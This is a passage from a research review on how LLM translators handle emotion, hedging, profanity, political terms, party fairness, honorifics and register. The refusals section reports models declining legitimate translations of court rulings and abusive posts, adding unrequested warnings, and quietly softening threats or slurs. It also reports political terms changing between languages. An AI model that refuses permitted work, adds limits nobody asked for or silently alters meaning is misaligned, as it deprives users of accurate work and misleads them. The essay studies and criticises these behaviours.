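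A larger experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. The researchers translated a million tokens of Italian science fiction from the website Wattpad into English, using TowerPlus-2B, a small LLM trained for translation, and NLLB, an older dedicated translation system. Both systems added emotional words. TowerPlus used more words of trust, surprise and anticipation than NLLB did, and the two differed most in highly emotional passages. The differences were modest, and nobody asked readers whether they noticed them. Together, the experiments suggest that each system changes emotion somewhat differently, mostly in highly emotional passages. They don't support the common complaint that machine translation flattens emotion.

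Mentioning emotion in the prompt may help AI translators preserve it. In *Beyond Semantics* (2026), small models translated texts into a second language and back, and classifiers checked whether the emotion was still recognisable. Most emotions were well preserved, but a few intense ones were not, especially when the second language was Polish. The European model EuroLLM produced the best results, with a prompt that mentioned emotion. The best and worst results came from different classifiers, so some of the apparent loss is probably due to the classifiers rather than the translations.

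### Doubt and hesitation

Translation can change how certain a speaker sounds as easily as how angry she sounds. In *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) counted positive, negative and "epistemic" words (those that express certainty or doubt). They compared the Kremlin's official English translations of Russian presidents' press conferences at G8 and G20 summits between 2000 and 2015 with Google Translate's, then did the same with three nineteenth-century Russian novels.

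In the press conferences, the Russian speakers used fewer epistemic words than is usual in Russian media texts. Both English versions, the official translation and Google Translate's, contained about as many as English texts usually do. So even the official translators made the speakers sound more typical of English than they had been of Russian. Human translators used a slightly wider range of epistemic words than the originals, whereas Google Translate tended to repeat the most common equivalent. This difference was statistically significant in the novels.

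Russian has several words that a translator could reduce to "apparently". *Vidimo* means that the speaker is inferring something from evidence, while *yakoby* means that someone else has claimed it and the speaker doubts it. If a minister dismissed an accusation with *yakoby* and it was translated as "apparently", the minister would seem to half accept the accusation. This error may matter more than a lost adjective, given how strongly hedges affected mock jurors. But the evidence that machines make it is weak, because it comes from Google Translate, which is not an LLM, and some totals in the paper's word counts don't match the rows above them.

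Hesitations affect how listeners judge emotion as well as credibility. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), people rated the emotions in speech recordings, exact transcripts, and transcripts without the "um"s and false starts. Removing the hesitations made speakers seem more afraid by 0.21 points and sadder by 0.29. The paper concludes that translators should keep hesitations and let the recipient interpret them. The evidence for a strict rule is weak, because the study used transcripts rather than translations and the overall effect on negative emotion was tiny. The study also gives reason for caution about automatic scoring, since people's emotion ratings correlated with each other's at 0.54 but with an LLM's at only 0.35.

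### Refusing, softening and translating faithfully

If the buyer writes, "This is the third bloody invoice you've got wrong," a model could refuse to translate the sentence because it contains a swear word. It could soften it to *Leider ist auch die dritte Rechnung fehlerhaft* ("Unfortunately the third invoice also contains errors"). Or it could write *Das ist schon die dritte verdammte Rechnung, die Sie falsch ausgestellt haben*, which keeps the swearing and the blame.

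A refusal is annoying, but the buyer can see it and try something else. Softening is harder to detect because the German reads well and the facts are right. She may wonder why the supplier doesn't seem to realise how angry she is. She may also be glad the next morning that her message was softened, which is one reason not to treat every softened translation as a failure.

A translator of coarse language has to match the strength of the original word, which depends on who is speaking, to whom, and where. A literal translation can be too strong or too weak. In Spain, *coño* is a vulgar word for the female genitals, but people use it as an everyday exclamation, and the literal English equivalent would be far more shocking. In Quebec French, *tabarnak*, which comes from the word for the tabernacle in a Catholic church, is among the strongest swear words, but shouting "Tabernacle!" in English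 would only confuse people.

### How often models refuse

Refusals are rare for ordinary text. In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) had two older models translate 997 general-purpose test sentences between English and four Slavic languages in March 2024. GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 0.55 per cent of cases and Google's PaLM-2 in 0.12 per cent. The blocked sentences all touched on subjects such as drugs, sex or explosives. The filter allowed "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" to be translated into Polish but not into Czech. Kot and colleagues point out that this would be a problem for anyone translating news.

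Social-media companies use automatic filters to find abuse, and the best filters often work in English. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, tested whether translating posts into English first improves detection. In 13 of 16 languages, translating first worked better than using original-language filters that hadn't been trained on similar posts. But Meta's small model Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate some of the abusive posts, so those posts never reached the filter. Extra training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in all 17 languages tested. When annotators checked a sample of posts that the original model had apparently refused, they found that the retrained version had translated every one.

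The refusal counts were less reliable in some languages. A program identified the refusals, and in Levantine Arabic only 40 per cent of the outputs it flagged were refusals. More complete translation helped the filter in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of training text. The same small Llama model also refused to translate some of the user-generated texts in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), even though the prompts included detailed translation guidelines.

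Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use LLMs on the court's own computers to draft translations between German, French and Italian. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, which can trigger a model's safety training. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, took 100 of the most severe passages from the court's published rulings and made versions in German, French, Italian and English. Five open-weight models translated and summarised them, and three LLM judges checked the results for refusals and added warnings, such as a note that the passage is disturbing. The table gives the percentages for translation.

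| Model | Refused | Added a warning | Added a warning when writing English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2 | 26.5 | 41.2 |

Gemma 4, a 2026 model from Google, almost never refused to translate but attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. It would have scored almost perfectly if only refusals had been counted. Wuhrmann and colleagues object to both refusals and warnings because they are distracting and can look like an attempt to influence how court employees judge the case.

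Refusal rates depended heavily on the output language. Llama refused 13.6 per cent of requests for French translations but only 1.9 per cent of requests for German translations of the same passages. Wuhrmann and colleagues think developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. The two models that often refused were also more likely to do so when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the translation. Refusals were partly random, since the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

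These rates are for the worst material in the court's archive, not its normal workload, and the test didn't include the largest commercial models. A single sentence telling Llama that it was working for a court halved its refusals on a sample that included many passages it had trouble with. A longer instruction that authorised sensitive content mainly reduced the warnings instead.

Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to measure softening, which they call sanitization, but their three judges disagreed too often for the scores to be usable. The zeros for Qwen therefore mean only that it answered without refusing or adding a warning, not that it translated the passages at full strength. The judges almost always agreed on whether a model had refused, so softening seems harder to judge consistently, which helps explain why researchers know much more about refusals.

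### Who needs the harsh version

Two papers from March 2026 disagree about whether a model should translate hateful or dangerous text. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a conscientious translator would stop translating such text. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 1,357 harmful texts along with ordinary tasks such as summarising. Translation was among the tasks most likely to produce harmful output, doing so for about 51 per cent of the texts on average. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) treats a request to translate a sensitive sentence as legitimate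 and counts refusal as an error.

The same refusal would therefore improve a model's result in one study and worsen it in the other. Chu and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether each output was harmful, so an accurate translation of a hateful text would normally count against the model. A model that quietly softened the text enough to pass the classifier would score better than one that translated it accurately.

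The disagreement is partly about different kinds of text. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because of the information in them, and a politer translation would be just as dangerous. The choice is therefore between translating and refusing, and Chu and colleagues have a good case for refusing. With an insult or a threat, the harm has usually happened already, and the translation is how someone else finds out about it. If a man sends his former wife a message that says "I'll kill you", and her lawyer receives "You will regret this", the softer translation protects only the sender.

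Courts need a translation that keeps the harsh language, because a judge may have to decide whether words amounted to a threat or to racial abuse and cannot do that from a paraphrase. Reporters also need it when a politician uses a slur. The editor may decide to print only part of the slur, but must know what the politician said to make that decision.

Moderators need accuracy even more, because they act on thousands of posts without reading the surrounding context. *CREST* (2025) used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to translate some of the data for its safety filter, with instructions to be faithful however sensitive the text was. It acknowledged that lost cultural cues could change how toxic a sentence seemed. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a method for preserving abusive expressions when translating Singlish, the English-based everyday speech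 of Singapore. People helped to select and check the examples, but implied abuse remained difficult. A sarcastic compliment about someone's ethnicity, for example, may contain no offensive word for the translator to preserve.

The opposite error, in which a translation is more offensive than the original, seems to be rare. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, reports added toxicity in fewer than 1.5 per cent of cases for every system tested. But the test sentences were all inoffensive, so the result doesn't show whether the systems would tone down an offensive one.

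There are still good reasons to soften a translation. A shopkeeper using a phone to talk to a tourist gains little from hearing every muttered obscenity. A teacher translating a newspaper for twelve-year-olds may want a milder version, and someone translating her own angry email may want help toning it down. In each case, though, someone has knowingly chosen the milder version. A model that doesn't know the purpose of a translation would do better to keep the full strength of the original and put any warning outside the translation, where readers can act on it or ignore it.

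### Terrorists, militants and the West Bank

Political terms pose a different problem, because the neutral word may be the one that one side uses. Calling someone a "terrorist" condemns him, while calling him a "militant" describes him as a fighter without judging whether he is right. "Judea and Samaria" is the Israeli government's name for the West Bank, and using it in English usually signals support for Israel's claim to the territory. Most other governments and news organisations say "West Bank".

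*Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation of Controversial Texts* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) examines how ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translated contested political terms between Hebrew and English. ChatGPT-4 moderated the language most. Its changes leaned left when translating from Hebrew into English and right when translating from English into Hebrew. Claude and Gemini stayed closer to the source.

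ChatGPT-4 may have tended to use whatever terms are normal in the language it was writing. This would explain the results more simply than a fixed political opinion, which would have pushed translations the same way in both directions. Hebrew news reports routinely call an attacker *mechabel*, "terrorist", and settlers and officials say *Yehuda ve-Shomron*, "Judea and Samaria". International reports in English more often say "militant" and "West Bank". A model that follows each language's habits will make an Israeli columnist sound more moderate in English and a British reporter sound more nationalist in Hebrew. This is the same domestication seen with proverbs, applied to political terms. The explanation leaves open whether such habits come from the training text or from later adjustments by developers.

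Changing the term is sometimes acceptable. In an Israeli bus timetable, "Judea and Samaria" may just be the official name of the district, and a foreign passenger will understand where the bus goes if the translation says "West Bank". The same change in a speech by a settler leader removes the claim he was making. If a translator keeps his term and adds "(the West Bank)", readers learn both what he said and which place he meant. A reporter summarising the speech rather than quoting it can use her own newspaper's term.

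The study covers one language pair, one conflict and three models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show how current models treat Crimea or Taiwan. "Left" and "right" also depend on where one places the centre, which is disputed. The study's most useful result may be that the other two models made fewer changes than ChatGPT-4, so ChatGPT-4's changes were not an unavoidable result of translating between Hebrew and English.

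### Are some parties translated worse than others?

Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether models translate some parties' speeches better than others', rather than how they translate particular words. The European Parliament publishes its debates with the speakers' names and parties, and its human translators had put the speeches into the other official languages. Lerner and Yvon matched the sentences across 21 languages, giving 420 translation directions. Five open models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, translated 23,386 sentences from 2011 in every direction.

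The results were scored against the Parliament's own translations using two automatic measures: sentence-level BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, and COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Neither measure's scores are comparable across language pairs. For example, a BLEU score of 25 is poor for a translation into English but good for one into Finnish, so averaging the raw scores would confuse the difficulty of the languages with the treatment of the parties.

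To avoid this, Lerner and Yvon used a *Borda count*, a method that began as a voting system. In each of the 420 directions, they ranked the eight political groups by score. The lowest got 0 points, the next 1, and so on up to 7 for the highest. A group's final result is its average:

*B = (sum of its points in all 420 directions) / 420*

If party made no difference, the rankings would be random and every group would average 3.5. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the models.

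| Political group | Position | By BLEU | By COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | radical left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | centre-left | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | green, regionalist | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals and Democrats | liberal | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | centre-right | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | right | 3.33 | 4.32 |
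| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | Eurosceptic right | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Non-attached members | no group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The large mainstream groups did best, and the radical left and the members without a group did worst. The other four models showed much the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training. Results did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. They were generally consistent, with the main exception of the Greens, who scored slightly above average by one measure and second from last by the other.

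A Borda count ranks the groups but doesn't measure the gaps between them. A group that trailed by 0.05 BLEU points in every translation direction would lose as many Borda points as one that trailed by ten. When Llama-3.1-70B translated into English, the Socialists' speeches averaged 41.59 on BLEU's 100-point scale, the Eurosceptic right's 41.54 and the radical left's 39.76. Few readers would notice a difference of one or two points, though some gaps were wider, such as the 3.7 points between the highest and lowest groups in German.

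A translation can also be worse without changing the speaker's political position. If a model turns a left-wing member's attack on austerity into clumsy Polish, the speech is still an attack on austerity. Lerner and Yvon cite separate work on errors that change a text's stance, but their own scores can't be used to distinguish such errors from awkward grammar. Clumsy wording could still hurt a politician. In the email experiment by Lim and colleagues, readers were less willing to help a sender whose message was unclear, and voters might react similarly to an unclear speech.

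The cause is uncertain. Some parties may talk more about subjects that are hard to translate, so Lerner and Yvon used the speakers' parliamentary committees as a rough guide to topic. Party still had an effect of its own in most language pairs. But each committee covers a broad range of subjects, and this check doesn't account for style. Members outside the mainstream may use more sarcasm, slogans or personal attacks, which are harder to translate than a statement of support for a directive.

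*PolERo* (2026), a study of how politicians evade questions, gives some support to the idea that style matters. It used NLLB to translate between Romanian and English. Answers that deflected or dodged the question received the lowest automatic quality scores. When the researchers read the translations, they found many of the supposed errors in Romanian acceptable, but deflections still had the most mistakes in both directions. Evasive answers may be harder to translate because they are deliberately vague, which gives the system less definite meaning to reproduce.

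Human judges would need to read a sample of the party translations to determine what the gap consists of, as Lerner and Yvon recommend. The models they tested were also small by current standards. The pattern hardly changed between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so a larger model might not remove it, but nobody has run the same test on the leading commercial systems.

### The language of the enemy

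*We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested whether a political judgement could enter a translation even when the text, a recipe, was not political. The prompts asked for the recipe in the language of the "enemy", the "aggressor", the "coloniser" or, as a neutral comparison, the "neighbour", without naming the language. The recipe was in English, and the instruction was in one of 17 languages. The dish was either a national one, such as borscht for Ukraine, or plain pancakes. Eight models from American, Chinese and French companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, each answered every version ten times, for 15,680 responses in all.

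The obvious reply is "Which language do you mean?" GPT-5 and Claude gave it more often than the other models, but most of the time the models picked a language without asking. They rarely refused outright. All eight sometimes translated into Russian when the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, and into Arabic when it was in Hebrew. Russian was the most common choice for almost every model and every wording. The models chose it even more often when the recipe was for pancakes, presumably because there was then no national dish to suggest a language. None of the models favoured its own developer's language, so the Chinese models didn't default to Chinese.

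The models varied in how freely they guessed the output language. Claude used 11 combinations of request and output language, and GPT-5 used 25. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and the four Chinese models each used between 35 and 42. Mistral Large almost never translated "coloniser", but it readily chose Russian for "aggressor", even when the request was in Spanish or Portuguese.

Many models explained their choice, often by referring to a war or an occupation. The paper's abstract says that Chinese models resolved the question silently, but its detailed results show this only for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Kimi K3, DeepSeek and GLM-5 were among the models that explained their choice most often. Explanations matter because a user who reads "I have assumed you mean Russian" can correct the assumption.

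The task was deliberately ambiguous, so it doesn't measure how often models make political guesses in normal use, where people nearly always name the language they want. It also doesn't show that a model takes sides. A Ukrainian who writes about "the enemy" during a war with Russia almost certainly means Russia, and a human translator would make the same guess. Gorovaia and colleagues warn against reading the choice of a language as an endorsement. The total for Russian is high partly because the study used four request languages from countries that Moscow once ruled. Another LLM classified the responses.

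Some guesses about which language a user wants are harder to defend. About a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arabs, and many of them write in Hebrew at work and speak Arabic at home. If one of them asked for a recipe in "the enemy's language" and received it in Arabic, the model would have labelled her family as the enemy. A more realistic version of this mistake could occur when a mediator asks a model to translate a proposal "for the other side" in a country where both sides speak two languages. The model doesn't need to guess, because it can ask the mediator which language she wants.

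## Whose norms the defaults follow

When a model writes *vous* to a stranger, it reproduces a habit that might come from French speakers in general, the people who wrote the French pages in its training text, professional translators, or the people who rated its answers. The model could have picked up the habit in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict text, or in *post-training*, when developers adjust it with example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. To trace a default to its source, a researcher would ideally change one part of the training, keep the rest the same and see whether the default changed. That is expensive, so most of the evidence is indirect.

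### Written text in pretraining

Merx and colleagues suggest that formal defaults come from the written style that dominates pretraining text. If so, the defaults should do harm mainly where people don't use that style. The correlations between a formal default and adaptedness across seven languages fit this prediction. They are −0.964 for social-media text and −0.821 for speech, but only −0.071 for news.

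A correlation of −0.964 is unlikely to arise by chance, even with only seven languages. These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the languages, and −0.964 means that the two rankings are one swap of neighbours away from being exact opposites. Of the 5,040 ways to order seven languages, only 14 come that close to perfect agreement or perfect opposition, so unrelated rankings would produce such a result about 0.3 per cent of the time. For speech the figure is 3.4 per cent, which is less convincing given that the researchers ran three of these tests.

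French provides some evidence that formality, rather than elaborate honorifics, explains the low scores of Hindi and Japanese. It has only a simple choice between two pronouns, yet because the two rankings are nearly opposite, it must have scored below German, Spanish, Italian and Dutch on social-media text. But this is one language in a test of one model, Gemma-3-27B. The correlation also doesn't show where the formal default came from, since post-training could have produced the same pattern. A direct test would compare models that differ only in the mixture of, say, news and chat in their pretraining data.

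The forum test is better evidence that models have learned habits specific to each language. Given the same scene between strangers online, Gemma used formal address in 7.4 per cent of German outputs, 72.3 per cent of Japanese and 89.8 per cent of Hindi. The low German figure doesn't mean that Gemma interpreted descriptions badly. When Merx and colleagues replaced the forum with a professional conference, descriptions that never mentioned formality produced the intended register 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for a direct instruction. They chose the conference after seeing the forum results, so the 93.1 per cent figure slightly overstates how well descriptions work.

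The test checked the output for formal words but didn't compare it with real forum posts, so it can't show whether Hindi speakers on forums are really so deferential. The use of honorifics also differs between kinds of text. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* reports a pilot study in which newspapers used honorifics for almost everyone, and notes that cricket fans on social media may drop them for players who have just lost. A model could therefore write authentic Hindi but follow the norms of newspaper editors when its user wanted to sound like a cricket fan.

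### Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali

The same study compared LLMs with one identifiable community, Wikipedia's editors. Hindi and Bengali speakers have to choose between honorific and plain forms even when talking about someone who isn't present. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with respect and *vah chikitsak hai* without it. The study used GPT-4o to classify the forms in the opening paragraphs of more than 10,000 articles in each language, most of them about people. On a sample, its labels matched those of native speakers 93 per cent of the time in Hindi and 85 per cent in Bengali.

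Wikipedia editors used honorifics in 77.9 per cent of the Hindi articles and 86.6 per cent of the Bengali ones. Wikipedia's editing policy doesn't tell them when to use honorifics, so these figures reflect their own habits. They used them more often for famous people than notorious ones, and less often for children and foreigners. In Hindi, 4.52 articles about men used honorifics for every one that didn't, compared with 2.12 articles about women. The gap was smaller in Bengali, at 7.37 for men and 5.50 for women. Malala Yousafzai, for example, gets honorifics in Bengali but not in Hindi.

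Six LLMs then wrote paragraphs about people with known attributes, such as age, gender and fame. They either wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali, or wrote in English and translated their own paragraph. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs with honorifics when the prompt included the person's name.

| Model | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, via English | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, via English |
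|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.1 | 85.3 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8 | 37.9 | 99.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 72.9 | 49.9 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.9 | 28.8 | 75.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.9 | 64.0 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Krutrim 2 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 53.3 |

The models' honorific use in directly written Hindi ranges from 17.9 to 92.9 per cent, which suggests that they haven't simply absorbed Wikipedia's habits. The gender differences don't match Wikipedia's either. In a regression estimating the separate effect of each attribute, where positive numbers mean more honorifics, Hindi Wikipedia scored 0.45 for men and −0.34 for women. In directly written Hindi about named people, Qwen's gap was even wider (0.43 for men and −0.96 for women), while Krutrim, an Indian model, used far more honorifics for women (−0.76 for men and 1.34 for women). Three of the six models used more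 honorifics for men and three used more for women. It would therefore be wrong to say that LLMs in general respect women less in Hindi, although a user of Qwen might reasonably think so.

The models differed even more from Wikipedia in how they treated foreigners. Wikipedia's editors used honorifics more readily for Indians than for foreigners. When the models translated paragraphs into Hindi without being given a name, all six did the opposite, though the difference was very small for GPT-4o.

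Wikipedia isn't necessarily the right standard. Two native speakers of each language said which form they would use in an article about each of 100 people. They chose honorifics about 81 per cent of the time in Hindi and 91 per cent in Bengali, slightly more often than Wikipedia articles use them, but speakers of the same language didn't always agree. The models are also old, and five of the six are small by current standards. The results are most useful as a warning against assuming that a model's language matches that of its best-known training source.

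### The predominance of English

Passing a text through English also seems to reduce the use of honorifics. In 10 of the table's 12 comparisons, the models used fewer honorifics when they translated their own English than when they wrote directly. GPT-4o's rate in Bengali fell from 85.3 to 48.8 per cent. When the prompts left out the person's name, the rate fell in 8 of the 12 comparisons. English "he" and "she" don't mark respect, so a model has to infer it from the description, and these models often seem to have defaulted to the plain form.

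When someone asks a model for a paragraph in Bengali, its English training might influence the result even though nothing is being translated. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this influence in the form of *translationese*, the traces that translation leaves in a text, such as an unusual mix of function words or sentence patterns. They trained a classifier for each language to distinguish people's original writing from human translations. The classifiers were over 99 per cent accurate in English, German, Spanish and Greek, and 87.5 per cent accurate in Pashto. They then applied each one to text that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B had written directly in that language.

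The models' writing resembled translation to some extent in every language, but more so outside English. Since even the English text did, some of what the classifier detects is probably just typical of LLM prose. The stronger resemblance in other languages could be because models carry English habits into them or, more simply, because much of the non-English text on the web was translated from English.

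A shared internal representation of informality could help such habits spread between languages. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) identifies features inside a model that are associated with informal language in English, Hebrew and Russian. Strengthening these features made the model's writing less formal in all three languages. If most of the casual speech in a model's training data is in English, it could also shape how the model writes casual Hebrew. But the forum test suggests that a model can still associate informality with different situations in different languages.

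English can also leave a translation halfway between two cultures. In a study by Tenzer and colleagues, GPT-4.5 with a plain prompt produced emails that combined Japanese honorifics with American first names. As the prompts included more about the reader and Japanese etiquette, four of the six features the researchers counted moved step by step towards Japanese norms. These were forms of address, the viewpoint from which requests were phrased, intensifying words, and the apologies and reasons around a request. Some of this movement came before the prompts included any etiquette, so the model must already have learned some of the conventions it had left out. The other two features, directness and softening words, didn't follow the expected pattern.

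### Reference translations and the rules behind them

Developers also train and test models on human translations, and the translators usually had rules to follow. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* examines four datasets of social-media posts translated between English and French or German. In all four, translators had to correct grammar and spelling and keep open swearing, but the rules differ on much of what makes a post sound casual.

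| In the original post | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched words ("gooooaaaalllll") | Standardise | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent |
| Capitals for emphasis | Standardise | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent |
| "gonna", "u" | Standardise | Standardise | Standardise | Find an equivalent |
| "TBH" | Spell out | Spell out | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent |
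| Repeated or missing punctuation | Standardise | Copy | Copy | Copy |

These rules follow from each team's goals. RoCS-MT standardised the posts before translation so that translators wouldn't make arbitrary choices about slang. FooTweets contains posts about the 2014 football World Cup for research on sentiment, so its translations needed to keep the excitement.

The researchers gave six LLMs each dataset's rules in turn and scored the results against the human translations. The permissive PFSMB rules raised Gemma-2-9B's score on PFSMB from 78.88 to 80.51 out of 100 but lowered its score on RoCS-MT from 76.36 to 74.54. RoCS-MT's own rules barely changed Gemma's score on that dataset, which suggests that it was already standardising by default. People who compared outputs for 50 PFSMB posts preferred the version produced with the dataset's rules in 38 per cent of cases and the default in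 12 per cent, with ties in the rest. Tower, a model with extra training on translation, produced much the same output whatever the rules were.

This shows that some models' defaults resemble one group of translators more than another, but not that the translators caused this, because edited text in pretraining would also teach a model to write "to be honest" for "TBH". A better test would be to train copies of one model on the same posts with different reference translations. According to Valentini and colleagues, *Lost in Literalism* (2025) traces the related problem of translationese partly to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

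Reference translations can also influence which model a developer releases. Merx and colleagues noticed that the human translations in their main benchmark were rather formal, so a developer who picked the model version that scored closest to those translations could end up with the more formal one. *Tower+* (2025), which describes a later model in the Tower family, uses an LLM judge to check which of two translations should count as better in training. The judge is instructed to consider the level of formality if the user has specified one. Otherwise, it relies on its own preferences, which the new model may inherit.

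### Training on human preferences

Post-training seems to make models more standard in how they write. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of post-training. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in several other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish. They measured how far each model adapted to its user with a ratio:

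*CR = (difference in dialect use between the replies) / (difference in dialect use between the requests)*

A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means everyone gets the same English. The model OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 for British spelling after pretraining, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after training on preferences. Its score for African American English started at only 0.022 and fell to almost zero. The model could still write the dialect. When asked to reply in the user's variety, it used features of African American English at 57 per cent of the rate found in authentic texts.

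Preference training reduced adaptation, but the pretrained model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones. Kou and colleagues also found that, in all ten families, preference training itself favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish. This finding is less certain because they chose that test after registering their plan, and the planned test gave a clear result in only two families.

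The bias may come partly from reward models, which score answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that these models tend to favour mainstream white American English over African American English. If a reward model gives "he be working" a lower score than "he is usually working", training will discourage the first even when the user writes that way.

The one exception to the loss of adaptation was that models kept answering formal requests formally at every stage. The experiment covered replies in English, but if translation works the same way, a model would match the register of a formal source text more reliably than that of a casual one. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) offers similar evidence. In English, the version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training came closest to the stylistic variety of human writing, while an instruction-trained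 version of GPT-3.5 wrote some texts in nearly the same style regardless of the intended genre.

Post-training can shape these defaults in different ways. *Apertus* (2025) reports using supervised fine-tuning to teach a multilingual open model to adapt its formality to the user's intent. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that when personal preferences conflicted with cultural norms, instruction training made Llama more likely to favor the individual's preferences, and DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to favor the cultural norms.

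An experiment on international politics shows how much post-training can change a model's judgements. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the pretrained and finished versions of seven small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. The models read about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a preference for the first answer wouldn't look like political bias. On a scale where 0 meant neutrality towards China, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 after it, equivalent to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

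In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction the developer's nationality would suggest. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly ended up favouring China, and another, Yi, moved the other way. The paper's title claims too much, since post-training also uses data. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't identify which part of post-training was responsible, or rule out that post-training exposed a preference the pretrained models already had. An earlier study, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), found the reverse on territorial disputes, where the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM had a bias score of 94.2 and its instruction-trained version had a score of 37.1.

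None of this evidence measures politeness. But if post-training can change which side a model's answers favor in a border clash, it could presumably also change how likely the model is to write *du*. Two models pretrained on similar text might then differ in how polite their translations are.

### The language of the prompt

The language of a request can affect the result independently of the text and the output language. Bladon and Bent tested this by translating the description of the incident and the question separately. With both in English, the French model Mistral scored −3.02 on China. With only the question in Chinese it scored −1.09, and with only the description in Chinese, −0.03. For Qwen, the language of each part mattered. Mistral also went from disfavouring France in English to favouring it in French, but in English it put only 9 per cent of its probability on the permitted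 answers, so its English scores are weak evidence. Translating both parts into Chinese moved five of the seven finished models towards China, which could easily be chance.

Gorovaia and colleagues also varied the language of the request in their recipe experiment. They couldn't determine whether the models' choices came from training text, safety training or something else.

An easy test for politeness would be to ask the model to translate the invoice email into German, writing the request in English, German, Japanese and Korean, and count how often it uses *Sie*. Neither study did this. If the language of the request does influence the result, a Korean buyer and an American buyer who each write the request in their own language could have the same model translate the same English email, yet differ in how formal they sound to the same German supplier.

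### Which speakers to follow

Even a model that follows French norms has to choose which French speakers to follow. People in Quebec generally say *tu* more readily than people in France, but their French isn't necessarily casual. *QFrBLiMa* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise Quebec French, instructs them not to equate it with slang, because it can also be formal, technical or institutional. A contract for a Montreal firm should therefore be in formal Quebec French. Yet users and researchers often don't specify a region. The evaluation prompts in *Tower+* name one for Chinese, Portuguese, Norwegian and Spanish, but not for any other language.

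Region can change what a form means. In Bogotá, many people say *usted*, the respectful Spanish "you", to their spouses and friends, so a program that counts *usted* as formal would misclassify a conversation between them. Age and class matter too. A young employee at a Berlin start-up may find *Sie* from a colleague cold, and a retired customer may find *du* from a bank insolent.

One option is to follow the majority, since most readers will find the result normal. But a model learns from what people have written, and those who write the most aren't necessarily typical speakers. The majority also depends on which speakers are counted. Most Spanish speakers live in Latin America and use *ustedes* for a group of friends, which sounds formal in Madrid, where people say *vosotros*.

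A translator that follows prestige usage protects speakers from other people's prejudices. Berk-Seligson's mock jurors thought better of witnesses whose interpreters used very formal English, and someone applying for a job in a second language would probably welcome that advantage. But prestige usage also makes everyone sound like the same educated professional. A teenager's message to a friend becomes stiff, and a witness may seem more at ease with the court than he was. Defaulting to it also treats one group's speech as neutral and everyone else's as a deviation, as Kou and colleagues found models doing in English.

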